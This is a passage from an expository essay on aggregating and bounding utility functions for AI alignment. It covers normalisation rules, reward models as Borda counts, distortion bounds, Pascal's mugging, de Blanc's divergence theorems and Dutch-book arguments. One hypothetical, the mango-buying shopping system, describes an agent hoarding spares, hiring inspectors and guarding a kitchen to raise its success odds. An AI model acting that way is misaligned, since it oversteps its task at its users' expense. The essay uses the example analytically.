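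Narrow rules can also produce cyclic choices. Suppose one theory has probability 0.4 and ranks C above B above A, a second has probability 0.3 and ranks A above C above B, and a third has probability 0.3 and ranks B above A above C. In pairwise choices, C beats B by 0.7 to 0.3, B beats A by 0.7 to 0.3, and A beats C by 0.6 to 0.4.

A broad rule needs a probability for every option that could arise. Adding copies of an option then doesn't change the result, provided that the copies and the original split the original's probability. But somebody has to supply the probabilities, and the decisions depend on which ones are used. MacAskill and colleagues use the agent's prior and accept that the result will often be impractical. Broad range normalisation needs only the best and worst conceivable outcomes, but these may not exist, and averaging functions whose bounds are unknown is a separate problem.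 Freeman's 2007 design avoids the averaging problem by giving everybody's utilities a common range of integers.

### People who care more

Under broad normalisation, some decisions can matter more to a person than others, but no one's life as a whole can matter more than anyone else's, because the rule gives everyone the same total spread. MacAskill and colleagues discuss the "utility monster", an imaginary person whose preferences are so strong that they would dominate any sum. Reducing her influence may be fair, but it also means ignoring how much she has at stake.

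Riedener (2021), in *Uncertain Values*, makes a related objection about theories. Suppose someone is certain that pleasure is valuable but unsure whether beauty is too. It seems natural that pleasure should be worth the same either way, since she has no doubts about it, and that more is at stake if beauty also counts. Now suppose that she has four options, offering neither good, pleasure only, beauty only, or both, and that each good that counts adds 1. Variance normalisation makes pleasure worth 2 if it is the only good but 1.41 if beauty also counts, and range normalisation makes it worth 1 and 0.5 respectively. Riedener argues that any rule based only on the pattern of the numbers will fail to account for which goods they represent.

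The alternative is to fix the scale with something that everyone values. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggested giving one dollar the same value under every theory. This is a local unit, meaning a scale set by giving a familiar small good a utility of 1. It keeps behaviour from depending on remote best and worst cases. But the commenter noted that if a dollar means almost nothing under some theory, setting its value to 1 inflates everything else that the theory values. Using a broad basket of resources instead of a dollar would reduce the problem.

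Caradonna and Raines (2026) generalise the idea of a common unit in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*. They define people's utilities as comparable when some change, described without reference to anyone's preferences, raises everyone's utility by the same amount wherever it occurs. They prove that a planner who uses such a unit, and otherwise accepts the economist Kenneth Arrow's conditions for collective choice, must maximise the sum of the utilities.

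However, several units usually qualify. Suppose two people face lotteries over no prize, a small prize and a large prize, with utilities of 0, 0.9 and 1 for the first person and 0, 0.1 and 1 for the second. If the unit is a shift of probability from no prize to the large prize, both functions count equally, and the result is range normalisation. If the unit is a shift from no prize to the small prize, the second person's function counts nine times as much as the first's, because the small prize adds only 0.1 to her utility, compared with 0.9 for the first person. With another permissible unit, the planner maximises the product of people's gains over the worst outcome, which tends to favour equal gains. Caradonna and Raines say that choosing between range normalisation and the alternatives takes further economic or moral considerations. They do not claim that their units measure how much anybody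 feels.

### What a reward model adds up

Developers of reward models usually pool comparisons from many people and fit one function, without explicitly applying any of these rules. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the fitted function nevertheless combines people's preferences in a specific way, ranking answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule, is the average probability that it beats another answer, across all people and alternatives.

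In their example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80 percent of customers lose 1 unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the grants, and 20 percent gain 10. Mentioning the grants raises average utility by 1.2, but most customers prefer answers without them, so the reward model learns to score those answers higher.

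The Borda count underweights extreme utilities because it replaces each person's utility for an answer with that answer's percentile among all the answers, then averages the percentiles. Someone whose utilities for three answers are 0, 1 and 100 has the same effect on the result as someone whose utilities are 0, 1 and 2. This is also a drastic kind of normalisation, since it equalises the gaps within each person's function as well as the overall spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that underweighting extreme utilities can be good or bad. It harmed the low-income students, but a system that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

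Borda count and average utility rank answers identically if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same reasonably behaved distribution for every answer. This condition fails for the grants, which divide people more than most topics do. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data. Their proof assumes that each person always picks the option they prefer.

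Their experiments used a dataset in which some annotators judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They tested reward models on pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. A model trained on the harmlessness data preferred the harmful answer in 3.7 percent of pairs, compared with 25.1 percent for one trained on the pooled data. Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained a model to predict a distribution of utilities for each answer, so that disagreement would produce a wide distribution. Ranking answers by the first percentile of that distribution reduced the rate from 25.1 to 13.4 percent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 percent.

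Adding a near-copy of an answer can also change which answer wins the Borda count. If 60 percent of people prefer A to B, A wins. Suppose we add C, a slightly worse paraphrase of B that everybody ranks just below it. A still wins 60 percent of its comparisons, but B now wins 70 percent on average, because it wins 40 percent against A and all of them against C. B therefore takes first place. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, although a designer must first define how similar two answers are. They also stress that the Borda result is an idealisation in which every answer can receive any score. A real reward model has to generalise, and can even rank an answer below one that every annotator considers worse.

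### How much average utility can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility can be lost when a system doesn't know everyone's utilities. It defines distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility the system could achieve with that knowledge to the average utility it actually achieves. A distortion of 2 means that people may get, on average, half the utility that was possible.

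Their model assumes that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, that each person follows the noisy-choice formula with the same β, and that the number of comparisons is unlimited. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible answers. Nash learning from human feedback, which skips the reward model, achieves exactly this figure. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat on average in a head-to-head comparison. The Borda count, and hence standard reward-model training, has a higher distortion, at most the square of the figure and at least about β when β is large.

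| β | Chance of choosing a best answer (1) over a worst (0) | Nash learning | Upper limit for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Gölz and colleagues consider 4.6 a plausible value and 2.34 "quite reasonable" as a worst case. The guarantee is worse when people choose more reliably, because their choices then reveal less about how strong their preferences are.

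The proof uses an example in which a small minority has a lot at stake. Let β be 4.6, and suppose that 2.3 percent of people give one special answer a utility of 1 and every other answer 0. The remaining 97.7 percent give the special answer 0 and every other answer 0.01. The minority's preference is a hundred times as strong, but it shifts choice probabilities only 43 times as much, because the curve flattens as utility differences grow. With these proportions, every pair of answers splits the population evenly, so no one can tell from the data which answer is special, even though its average utility is 0.023 and the others' is 0.0098, a ratio of 2.34.

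Developers normally also require the trained model to stay close to its starting point. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee under this restriction, but the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with β. Suppose most comparisons are between a popular answer c and either a or b. The reward model fits those comparisons well but may rank a and b in the wrong order. If it does, and the starting model almost never produces c, the trained model has to choose between a and b and picks the worse one. When the compared pairs are not drawn independently, the distortion has no upper limit.

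These are worst cases, and they assume a common scale. The limits of 0 and 1 fix the unit, and using the same β for everyone makes people who choose carelessly look as if they have weaker preferences.

Later work tries to get below the bound by collecting more information. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person instead of one are enough to identify the types of people in a population and how common each type is. A system could then optimise for other goals too, such as equality. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) models an addition that is easier to collect, namely whether a preference is strong or weak. Many preference datasets already include this, and people find it easier to give than a number.

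Brodkey, Tamez and Roth's *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) instead lets the system give different people different answers. If half the users get a utility of 1 from one answer and 0 from the other, and the rest have the opposite tastes, any single policy averages 0.5, while a system that can tell the groups apart averages 1. Their algorithm meets the bound of Gölz and colleagues for every group on a prespecified list at once, even when the groups overlap. The distortion approaches 1 for groups whose members share a favourite answer that the system is allowed to give.

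Brodkey and colleagues used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then measured the distortion for the worst-off group. The distortion averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning. The gain depends on knowing something relevant about each user. If group membership is unrelated to people's tastes, the original bound still applies.

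## How remote possibilities take over when utility is unbounded

Even if a system has a person's exact utility function, including its scale, it still has to deal with uncertainty about the world. If the function is unbounded, very improbable outcomes can contribute more to expected utility than all the likely ones together.

The classic example is the St. Petersburg game. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the prize starts at $2 and doubles with every further toss. The game ends on toss n with probability 1/2^n and then pays 2^n dollars, so every possible length adds one dollar to the expected prize:

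(1/2)·2 + (1/4)·4 + (1/8)·8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

Most games would pay very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* notes that half of them pay only $2 and three quarters pay $4 or less. A game that lasts forty tosses would pay $1.1 trillion, but that happens about once in 1.1 trillion games.

With money, the paradox is easy to avoid, because an extra dollar matters less to someone who is already rich. If utility is the logarithm of the prize, the game is worth the same as a certain $4. But if utility is unbounded, whoever runs the game can raise the prizes until their utilities double with each toss, which makes the expected utility infinite again.

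### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a case that, unlike the St. Petersburg game, has no known odds. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation, 3^^3 is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is a tower of threes with that many layers. 3^^^^3 is vastly larger still. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the probability that the threat is real is far greater than 1/3^^^^3.

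The threat exploits Solomonoff induction, a standard way of assigning probabilities that formalizes Occam's razor. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program and halves its probability for every extra bit of length. Adding an arrow takes only a few bits, so the stakes can grow far faster than the probability shrinks.

If paying the stranger is even slightly more likely to save the victims than to kill them, that difference in probability multiplied by 3^^^^3 outweighs everything else at stake. The two possibilities cancel only if they are exactly equally likely. A person would dismiss the stranger, but Yudkowsky worried about an AI that would calculate these probabilities and act on whatever tiny difference remained.

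Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) retold the story as a dialogue with finite stakes, so objections to infinite quantities don't resolve it. The story doesn't need magic either. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), the mugger wants a pint of beer and appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action affects it.

An online version from 2011 combines the mugging with the St. Petersburg game. The mugger claims to be a god who, for a dollar, will toss a coin until it lands heads and then improve the universe by an amount that doubles with every tails. Let p be the probability that the offer is real, and d the utility of the smallest improvement.

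| Tails before the first heads | Probability | Utility gained | Added to expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | p/2 | d | pd/2 |
| 1 | p/4 | 2d | pd/2 |
| 2 | p/8 | 4d | pd/2 |
| N | p/2^(N+1) | 2^N·d | pd/2 |

The total expected value is infinite for every p above zero, so the mugger doesn't need to guess how large a number would overcome the victim's scepticism. If the first dollar achieves nothing, the second has the same infinite expected value, and so on until the victim has no money left. The offer included a real payment address, but nobody had sent anything by 7 June 2011.

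Strictly speaking, the victim can't choose between paying and refusing by comparing their expected utilities, because both are infinite, as in the durian example. Someone who refuses today might still pay tomorrow, and any chance of that makes the expected utility of refusing infinite too.

### De Blanc's theorems

The problem does not depend on anyone making such an offer. Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, modelled the environment as an unknown function that turns any whole number the agent submits into another whole number. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and is considering a new one, k. De Blanc makes three assumptions:

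- Every computable function that fits the results so far has a positive probability.
- These probabilities have a computable lower limit. Given a program's position in a list of all programs, an algorithm can return a positive number that the probability of the corresponding function never falls below. The probabilities themselves need not be computable.
- Utility is unbounded, and its absolute value is never less than some unbounded computable function.

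He proves that the expected utility of k is then undefined, because the sum that defines it does not converge. The proof constructs hypotheses whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities could shrink at any computable rate.

1. Let B(x) be the largest output that any program up to number x in the list gives for input k, leaving out programs that never halt.
2. B overtakes every computable function infinitely often. Otherwise some computable function would stay level with B or ahead of it from some point on, and adding a constant would give a computable function F that is ahead everywhere. But a program can use its own position in the list, so some program at position m outputs F(m). B(m) is then at least F(m), which is a contradiction.
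3. Turn each program n into a hypothesis about the environment. For inputs the agent has already tried, the hypothesis gives the observed results. For any other input, it runs program n on k and returns something whose utility, in absolute value, is at least as large as the program's output.
4. This conversion is mechanical, so the lower limits on the new hypotheses' probabilities are computable too. Let q(x) be a computable whole number so large that none of the hypotheses built from programs up to x has a probability below 1/q(x).
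5. By step 2, B(x) is at least q(x) for infinitely many x. In each case, the program with the largest output yields a hypothesis with a utility of at least q(x) in absolute value and a probability of at least 1/q(x). Multiplied together, they come to at least 1.
6. A sum with infinitely many terms of size 1 or more cannot converge.

A computable utility function gives every input a well-defined expected utility only if it is bounded. The converse also holds, because a bounded function always has a finite expected value.

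De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that acts repeatedly. The environment responds to the agent's actions with perceptions, and utility depends on the entire infinite sequence of perceptions. He requires utility to be "computably unbounded", meaning that an algorithm can sometimes compute, from a finite run of perceptions, a minimum utility that holds whatever follows, and that these minimums can be arbitrarily high. The proof uses environments that search for a run with a high enough minimum and then show it to the agent. These environments also produce everything the agent has seen so far with certainty, so Bayes' rule never lowers their probability. The expected utility of every policy is therefore infinite or undefined. If utility is also computably unbounded below, it is always undefined.

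These environments give the same utility whatever the agent does, so their contributions cancel when policies are compared one environment at a time. But a slightly longer program can give that utility only to agents that take one particular action, and its contribution doesn't cancel. An agent that compared policies this way would devote itself to guessing which actions a hypothetical genie is most likely to reward.

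### Which assumption to give up

De Blanc's 2009 theorem assumes that utility depends on perceptions. He considers this perhaps its most questionable assumption and compares it to caring about one's perception of family and friends instead of the people themselves. The theorem doesn't cover other kinds of utility functions, but their expected utilities may still fail to converge, and he thinks the argument may extend to some of them.

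Some uncomputable utility functions also avoid the problem. Suppose the utility of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Utility is then unbounded, but only environments with long programs can produce high utility, and long programs are improbable enough to keep the expected value finite. However, this function doesn't describe what anyone wants. De Blanc also suggests excluding some computable environments, but then no evidence could convince the agent that it was in one of them. He concludes that bounding the utility function may be the simplest approach.

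*Utility need not be bounded* proposes different axioms that keep utility unbounded and admit gambles like St. Petersburg as "second-class citizens" with infinite utility. This treatment is reasonable if such gambles are rare, but under de Blanc's assumptions no policy has a finite expected utility.

A single St. Petersburg gamble is enough to challenge the idea that a gamble's value depends only on its probabilities and prizes. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane prove that coherent preferences cannot treat all such gambles with the same probabilities and prizes as equally good. Suppose X is the prize in a St. Petersburg game, measured in utility, and an extra coin is tossed beforehand. Gamble H pays 2 if the extra coin lands heads and 2X if it lands tails, and gamble T does the reverse. Each has the same probabilities and prizes as X. If each were also as good as X, the two together would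 be as good as 2X, but they always pay 2X + 2, which is better.

Recent work on universal agents avoids the divergence by restricting the utility function. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) generalise AIXI, a theoretical agent that weights every computable environment by its simplicity and maximises total reward. They replace reward with a utility function over entire histories of actions and perceptions, and show that a best policy exists if this function is continuous, meaning that histories which agree for long enough have nearly the same utility.

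With finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step, a continuous function of this kind is always bounded. If it were unbounded, there would be a first step for which utility is unbounded over the histories that begin with it, then a second step following it for which the same is true, and so on. The function would not be continuous at the infinite history formed by these steps. The result is therefore consistent with de Blanc's theorems and does not support unbounded utility.

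Wyeth and Hutter also show that bounding utility does not by itself guarantee that a best policy exists. In their example, an agent that first takes a certain action at time t receives 1 − 1/t. The payoff never exceeds 1, but waiting one more step always increases it.

### Infinite expected losses from ordinary statistics

De Blanc's agent considers every computable world, but uncertainty about a single number can have the same effect. Economists often give consumption C the utility C^(1−α)/(1−α), where α measures aversion to risk. With α = 2 this is −1/C, which is always negative and falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Geweke (2001), in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility*, showed that whether expected utility exists for functions of this family is sensitive to the probability distribution and to prior information. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting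 the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, credits Geweke with the central example and applies it to climate policy.

Set present consumption at 1 and let Y be the logarithm of future consumption. Suppose Y follows a normal distribution whose mean μ and standard deviation s are known. The expected marginal utility, which measures how much an extra unit of guaranteed future consumption is worth, is then

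exp(−αμ + α²s²/2)

and this is finite. Now suppose that nobody knows s, so a forecaster has to estimate it from n past observations. The forecast becomes an average over bell curves of every width, with less weight on the widest. Weitzman uses a standard prior for s, proportional to 1/s^k. The resulting forecast is a Student's t distribution, which has a heavy tail: far from the centre, its density falls only as fast as |y|^−(n+k). Meanwhile, marginal utility is e^(−αy), which grows exponentially as y falls. Exponential growth eventually outpaces any power, so the expected value is infinite however many observations there are. For α above 1, the expected loss of utility is infinite too.

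Suppose α is 2, n + k is 100, and past growth varied by only a few percent. Each drop of 1 in Y multiplies marginal utility by 7.4. Between −10 and −11, the density falls by a factor of nearly 14,000, so the contribution to the average shrinks, but between −100 and −101 the density falls only by a factor of 2.7, so the contribution grows. The turning point is near −50, where consumption is about 2 × 10^−22 of today's, and more data move it further out without ever removing it.

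Weitzman keeps the answer finite by putting a floor under consumption, based on how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. With α = 2, valuing survival at 100 times consumption per person puts the floor at about 1 percent of present consumption and caps marginal utility at about 10,000. Valuing it at 1,000 times puts the floor at about 0.1 percent and the cap at about a million. By his "dismal theorem," expected marginal utility grows without limit as the value of survival does, for any finite amount of data. The choice of floor can therefore largely determine the answer, and experience offers little guidance on where to put it.

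Weitzman thinks this matters in practice because the chance of extreme warming is not negligible. From 22 climate studies, he estimated a 5 percent chance that warming eventually exceeds 10°C and a 1 percent chance that it exceeds 20°C, though he calls these estimates crude.

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agrees that the choice of distribution matters but concludes that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. Weitzman himself notes that a prior can avoid the infinity if the probability of large values of s falls faster than any power of 1/s. The finite answer then depends on exactly how fast it falls.

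Horowitz and Lange (2014) show in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty* that even where Weitzman's method applies, society should spend only a finite amount on protection. Only the first sliver of guaranteed future consumption has infinite value. Once society has set aside an amount c that survives every disaster, consumption cannot fall below c, so marginal utility cannot exceed c^−α. This is a good answer to the fear that the theorem would justify unlimited spending, but it assumes that the reserve is safe. If a catastrophe could also destroy the reserve, the infinite value might return.

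Ñíguez, Paya and colleagues (2012), in *On the stability of the constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility*, change the forecast instead. They multiply a bell curve by a polynomial, which can capture lopsided and sharply peaked data while keeping expected utility finite. They fit the resulting distribution to 598 months of US consumption growth. In their learning example, the polynomial's coefficients are uncertain but the width of the underlying bell curve is fixed, which leaves out the uncertainty that produced Weitzman's heavy tail.

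### Penalising claims of large stakes

An agent with unbounded utility could still have finite expected utilities if it assigned sufficiently low probabilities to large stakes. In the 2011 mugging, suppose the chance that the mugger can deliver an improvement of 2^N·d is p/4^N, rather than staying at p as N grows. Each entry in the last column of the table is then a quarter of the one above it, and the entries add up to two thirds of pd.

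One argument for such a penalty is that if a single person controls the fate of N others, nearly everyone in that world is one of the N. Anybody should therefore assign a probability of roughly 1/N to being the person in control. This penalty depends on the number of people affected. One that depended directly on utility would be harder to justify, because two observers with the same evidence would disagree about the mugger's powers if one cared more about the victims. Yudkowsky also considered penalising hypotheses that require a lot of computation, but worried that this would favour a universe in which the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop.

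The most serious difficulty is that a penalty strong enough to justify refusing the mugger is also too strong for any realistic amount of evidence to overcome. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), a stranger offers to save 10^(10^100) lives for five dollars, and the listener gives this a probability below 1 in 10^(10^100). The stranger then snaps their fingers and a giant silhouette appears. Suppose the listener sees a series of independent wonders like this, each a million times more likely if the stranger is telling the truth. Reaching even odds would take more than 10^99 of them, while the known universe contains about 10^80 atoms. The same penalty would require physicists to reject a well-designed experiment if its result implied that humanity could have enough descendants.

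With a penalty of exactly one in N, the listener doesn't have to ignore the stranger altogether. After million-to-one evidence, the expected number of lives saved is about a million, whatever number the stranger names. The penalty leads to sensible decisions, but the listener still has to regard the offer as almost certainly false, no matter how much evidence anyone could collect.

*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* nevertheless defends penalties as the most promising way to justify the claim that refusing a mugger is not irrational, which its author considers obvious. It concedes that penalties don't eliminate recklessness entirely, since an agent might still accept some long shots.

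### Ignoring very small probabilities

The other way to keep utility unbounded is to leave the probabilities unchanged but ignore the smallest ones. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) bases this on a common defence of expected utility, that someone who takes many similar gambles will end up with roughly the average result. That defence fails for the mugger's offer. Suppose a deal has a 10^−21 probability of creating 10^100 happy lives. Someone who accepted one such deal every second for 60 years would make 1.9 billion deals, with a 99.9999999998 percent chance that none of them paid off.

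The proposed rule is to ignore any event that would happen less than once, on average, over a lifetime of such deals. According to the post, this threshold is too high, because it would mean not wearing seat belts, but the post has no principled way to choose a lower one. Any sharp threshold also makes behaviour change abruptly. If a disaster worse than everything else combined happens on average once every 80.01 years, a person who expects to live for 80 years ignores it, but if it happens once every 79.99 years, preventing it becomes the purpose of their life. A commenter pointed out that people who follow such a rule are easy to exploit. An organiser could offer 10,000 of them a lottery in which 9,999 ticket holders receive $1 each and the remaining one pays $20,000. If they ignore chances of one in 10,000, they all take a ticket, and the organiser makes $10,001.

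An even greater problem is that the rule depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. Suppose an unhealthy diet adds a one-in-a-million chance of each of a million diseases. Each risk may be small enough to ignore on its own, but if the risks are independent, the chance of getting at least one disease is 63 percent.

The same flaw appears in the St. Petersburg game. In the 2011 version, suppose the offer is certainly real and the agent ignores outcomes with probabilities below one in a million. It then counts runs of up to 18 tails and values the game at 9.5d. But 19 or more tails, taken as a single outcome, has a probability of about 1.9 in a million, which is above the threshold, and its expected utility is infinite.

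The agent could avoid this by ranking all outcomes by utility and discarding a one-in-a-million share of the probability at each end, because the result would not depend on how it grouped the outcomes. But it would still ignore a one-in-two-million risk of catastrophe in every decision. After a million independent decisions of this kind, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 39 percent.

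## What a bound on utility means, and what it costs

Penalising large claims and ignoring small chances both allow unbounded utility. The other remedy is to limit utility itself, which de Blanc thought might be the simplest approach. A utility function is bounded above if no outcome's utility exceeds some finite number, and bounded below if no outcome's utility falls below some finite number. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, uses "boundedness" to mean that both hold, so every utility lies between −M and M for some finite M. A function can also have only one bound, like the utility −1/C in Weitzman's example, which is bounded above but not below.

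The share of the utility range that familiar outcomes take up, such as losing five dollars, is what matters about a bound. The bound's numerical size means nothing on its own, because rescaling the utility function changes it.

A bound is also different from diminishing returns. The table gives three ways to value n years of good life.

| Years (n) | Logarithm (base 10) of n | n/(n + 100) | Clipped at 100 years |
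|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.091 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.909 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 0.9999 | 1 |
| 10^12 | 12 | 0.9999999999 | 1 |

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) point out in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that diminishing returns produce a bound only if they diminish quickly enough. The logarithm, for example, grows ever more slowly but eventually passes any number. Someone whose utility is the logarithm of their years of life would give up a certain 1,000 years for a gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of 10^3,000,001 years and a single year otherwise.

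The function n/(n + 100) approaches a bound of 1 but never reaches it. Someone with this function always prefers more years, but would not exchange a certain 1,000 years for a 90 percent chance of any number of years, because the certain years have a utility of about 0.909 and the gamble's expected utility is always below 0.9. *Utilitarianism is irrational or self-undermining* mentions a similar curve, the arctangent of total welfare, which can rank any prospect as long as populations are finite. Clipping is a cruder way to produce a bound. It gives every life of 100 years or more the same utility, so the person would not care whether she lived for a century or a million years.

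### What a bound does not prevent

Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and a mugger demands five dollars with a threat that has a probability of 1/X of being real. The person being mugged can lose at most 1, so averting the threat is worth at most 1/X to her, and the mugger can't raise that limit by threatening 3^^^^3 people instead of a million. But she still pays if the threatened loss is close to the whole range and five dollars are worth less than about 1/X. If the probability of such a threat being real is one in a trillion, for example, she refuses when five dollars are worth a billionth of her range and pays when they are worth 10^−15 of it.

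Where the bound lies therefore matters as much as whether it exists. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, an essay in favour of bounds, objects that a bound low enough to matter in practice looks like insensitivity to scale, while a bound as high as 3^^^^3 is in practice the same as having none.

A bound also doesn't make an agent easy to satisfy. Suppose a shopping system gets utility 1 if the shopper ends up with a ripe mango and 0 otherwise. When it is 99.9 percent sure of success, it can still gain 0.0009 in expected utility by raising the chance to 99.99 percent. If nothing else enters its utility function, it will buy spare mangoes, hire inspectors and guard the kitchen for that gain. It has no reason to stop while any action would raise the chance further.

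### A lottery that is better than itself

The main arguments for a bound try to show that preferences without one are inconsistent. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published an impossibility result in 2022 that uses three premises:

- Antisymmetry: two lotteries are never each better than the other.
- Unbounded utilities: there is a baseline outcome and an endless series of prizes. The first prize is better than the baseline, and a fair coin toss between the baseline and the next prize is always better than the current prize for certain.
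- Dominance: replacing every branch of a lottery with something better makes the whole lottery better, even if it has infinitely many branches.

The following lottery makes them collide.

| Outcome | Probability | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1/3 | Prize 1 |
| Prize 1 | 1/3 | Coin toss between baseline and prize 2 |
| Prize 2 | 1/6 | Coin toss between baseline and prize 3 |
| Prize 3 | 1/12 | Coin toss between baseline and prize 4 |
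| … | half the previous one | … |

Every replacement is an improvement, so by dominance the new lottery is better than the old one. But the new lottery has the same probabilities as the old one. The prizes had a total probability of 2/3, and half of that goes to the baseline, so the baseline again has 1/3. Prize 1 gets the baseline's old 1/3, prize 2 gets half of prize 1's old probability, or 1/6, and so on. The lottery is therefore better than itself, which antisymmetry forbids.

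The proof doesn't use expected utility or require preferences to be complete or transitive. Its conclusion doesn't apply to a bounded utility function, because such a function violates the second premise. Once a prize is more than halfway from the baseline to the bound, no coin toss between the baseline and something better is preferred to it.

Defenders of unbounded utility usually keep dominance for finitely many branches but reject it for infinitely many. The commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* who questioned where a bound could lie defends this kind of response with the series −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − …. Pairing the terms from the start gives 1 + 1 + 1 + …, but pairing them from the second term on gives −1 − 1 − 1 − …. Mathematicians accept that the series has no sum, and they don't conclude from this that there must be a largest integer.

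This reply has a drawback that Beckstead and Thomas describe for every theory they call reckless. On a reckless theory, an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough finite payoff is better than any given payoff for certain. We can therefore choose payoffs so that a 1/2 chance of x₁ beats x₀, a 1/4 chance of x₂ beats x₁, a 1/8 chance of x₃ beats x₂, and so on. A gamble that pays each xₙ with probability 1/2^n is then better than every payoff it can produce. Suppose someone owns one of two independent gambles of this kind, which offer the same payoffs with the same probabilities. Once she learns her result, she would pay to swap it for the other gamble, whatever the result was.

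Another option is to reject the proof's hidden assumption that preferences depend only on the probability of each outcome. Seidenfeld and colleagues' result about St. Petersburg games already gave reason to doubt that assumption. Christiano thinks unbounded utility probably leads to abandoning probability as the way to represent uncertainty, which is a lot to give up.

A third option is to rule out the troublesome lotteries. Suppose each planet adds 1 to utility, and the universe has exactly n planets with probability 1/2^n. Utility is then unbounded, but its expected value is only 2. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* objects that this requires a prior that penalises large numbers, which raises the same difficulties as it does in the mugging. In reality, the probabilities of larger outcomes may not fall fast enough to keep expected utility finite. Current physics does not clearly rule out civilisations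 that last almost forever on very little energy, or a universe vastly larger than the part anyone can observe. Either possibility would increase the number of lives by a factor far larger than the odds against it.

### Good bets that add up to a loss

The philosopher Vann McGee argued in 1999 that an agent with unbounded utility is vulnerable to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) presents the bets as an offer from a man who will toss a fair coin until it lands tails. The bettor values every extra dollar equally.

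| Bet | Loss | Gain | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if the coin never lands tails | $3 if the first tails is on toss 1 | $1.50 |
| 2 | $4 if it is on toss 1 | $9 if it is on toss 2 | $0.25 |
| 3 | $10 if it is on toss 2 | $21 if it is on toss 3 | $0.125 |
| 4 | $22 if it is on toss 3 | $45 if it is on toss 4 | $0.0625 |

The list of bets continues forever. If the first tails comes on toss 3, the bettor gains $21 on bet 3, loses $22 on bet 4, and neither wins nor loses on the rest. The net loss is the same whichever toss first comes up tails, so anyone who accepts all the bets loses exactly $1.

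The case of someone who stops early shows how this is possible. Accepting only the first ten bets gives a 99.8 percent chance of losing $1 and a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning $3,069, for an expected gain of almost $2. Each further bet makes the possible win larger but less likely, and accepting all of them leaves no way to win.

The argument works only if utility is unbounded, because the stakes double forever. If utility is bounded, and each bet improves the bettor's prospects given the bets she already holds, then all the bets together must improve them too. The underlying reason, as a comment on *Trust in Bayes* notes, is that the expectation of the sum equals the sum of the expectations when utilities are bounded, which can fail without a bound.

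Arntzenius and colleagues reject a different premise, that a package of individually favourable bets must be favourable. In their example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat any finite number of them, but she is expelled from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Each extra piece leaves her better off, whatever else she takes, but taking every piece is a disaster. Only one apple and one garden are at stake, so unbounded utility cannot be the cause of the problem. They advise choosing between complete sets of bets. Accepting a finite number of McGee's bets is better than accepting none, and accepting all of them is worse.

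This advice only helps someone who can decide on the whole set at once. An agent who receives the offers one at a time, and can neither commit in advance nor influence her later choices, will accept them all. Arntzenius and colleagues agree, and say that she is rational but suffers because she cannot bind herself. They also think that unbounded preferences can be perfectly coherent. Their example is Methuselah, who would prefer any chance of extra years of life, however small, to a guaranteed dollar if the number of years were large enough.

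McGee concedes that mortals never face infinitely many bets, but thinks it would be surprising if rationality depended on that. The reply to McGee still seems sufficient, because ordinary dominance reasoning also fails in the apple case. Christiano's result is harder to answer this way, because it compares single lotteries and doesn't require anyone to make infinitely many choices.

### Timidity, recklessness or intransitivity

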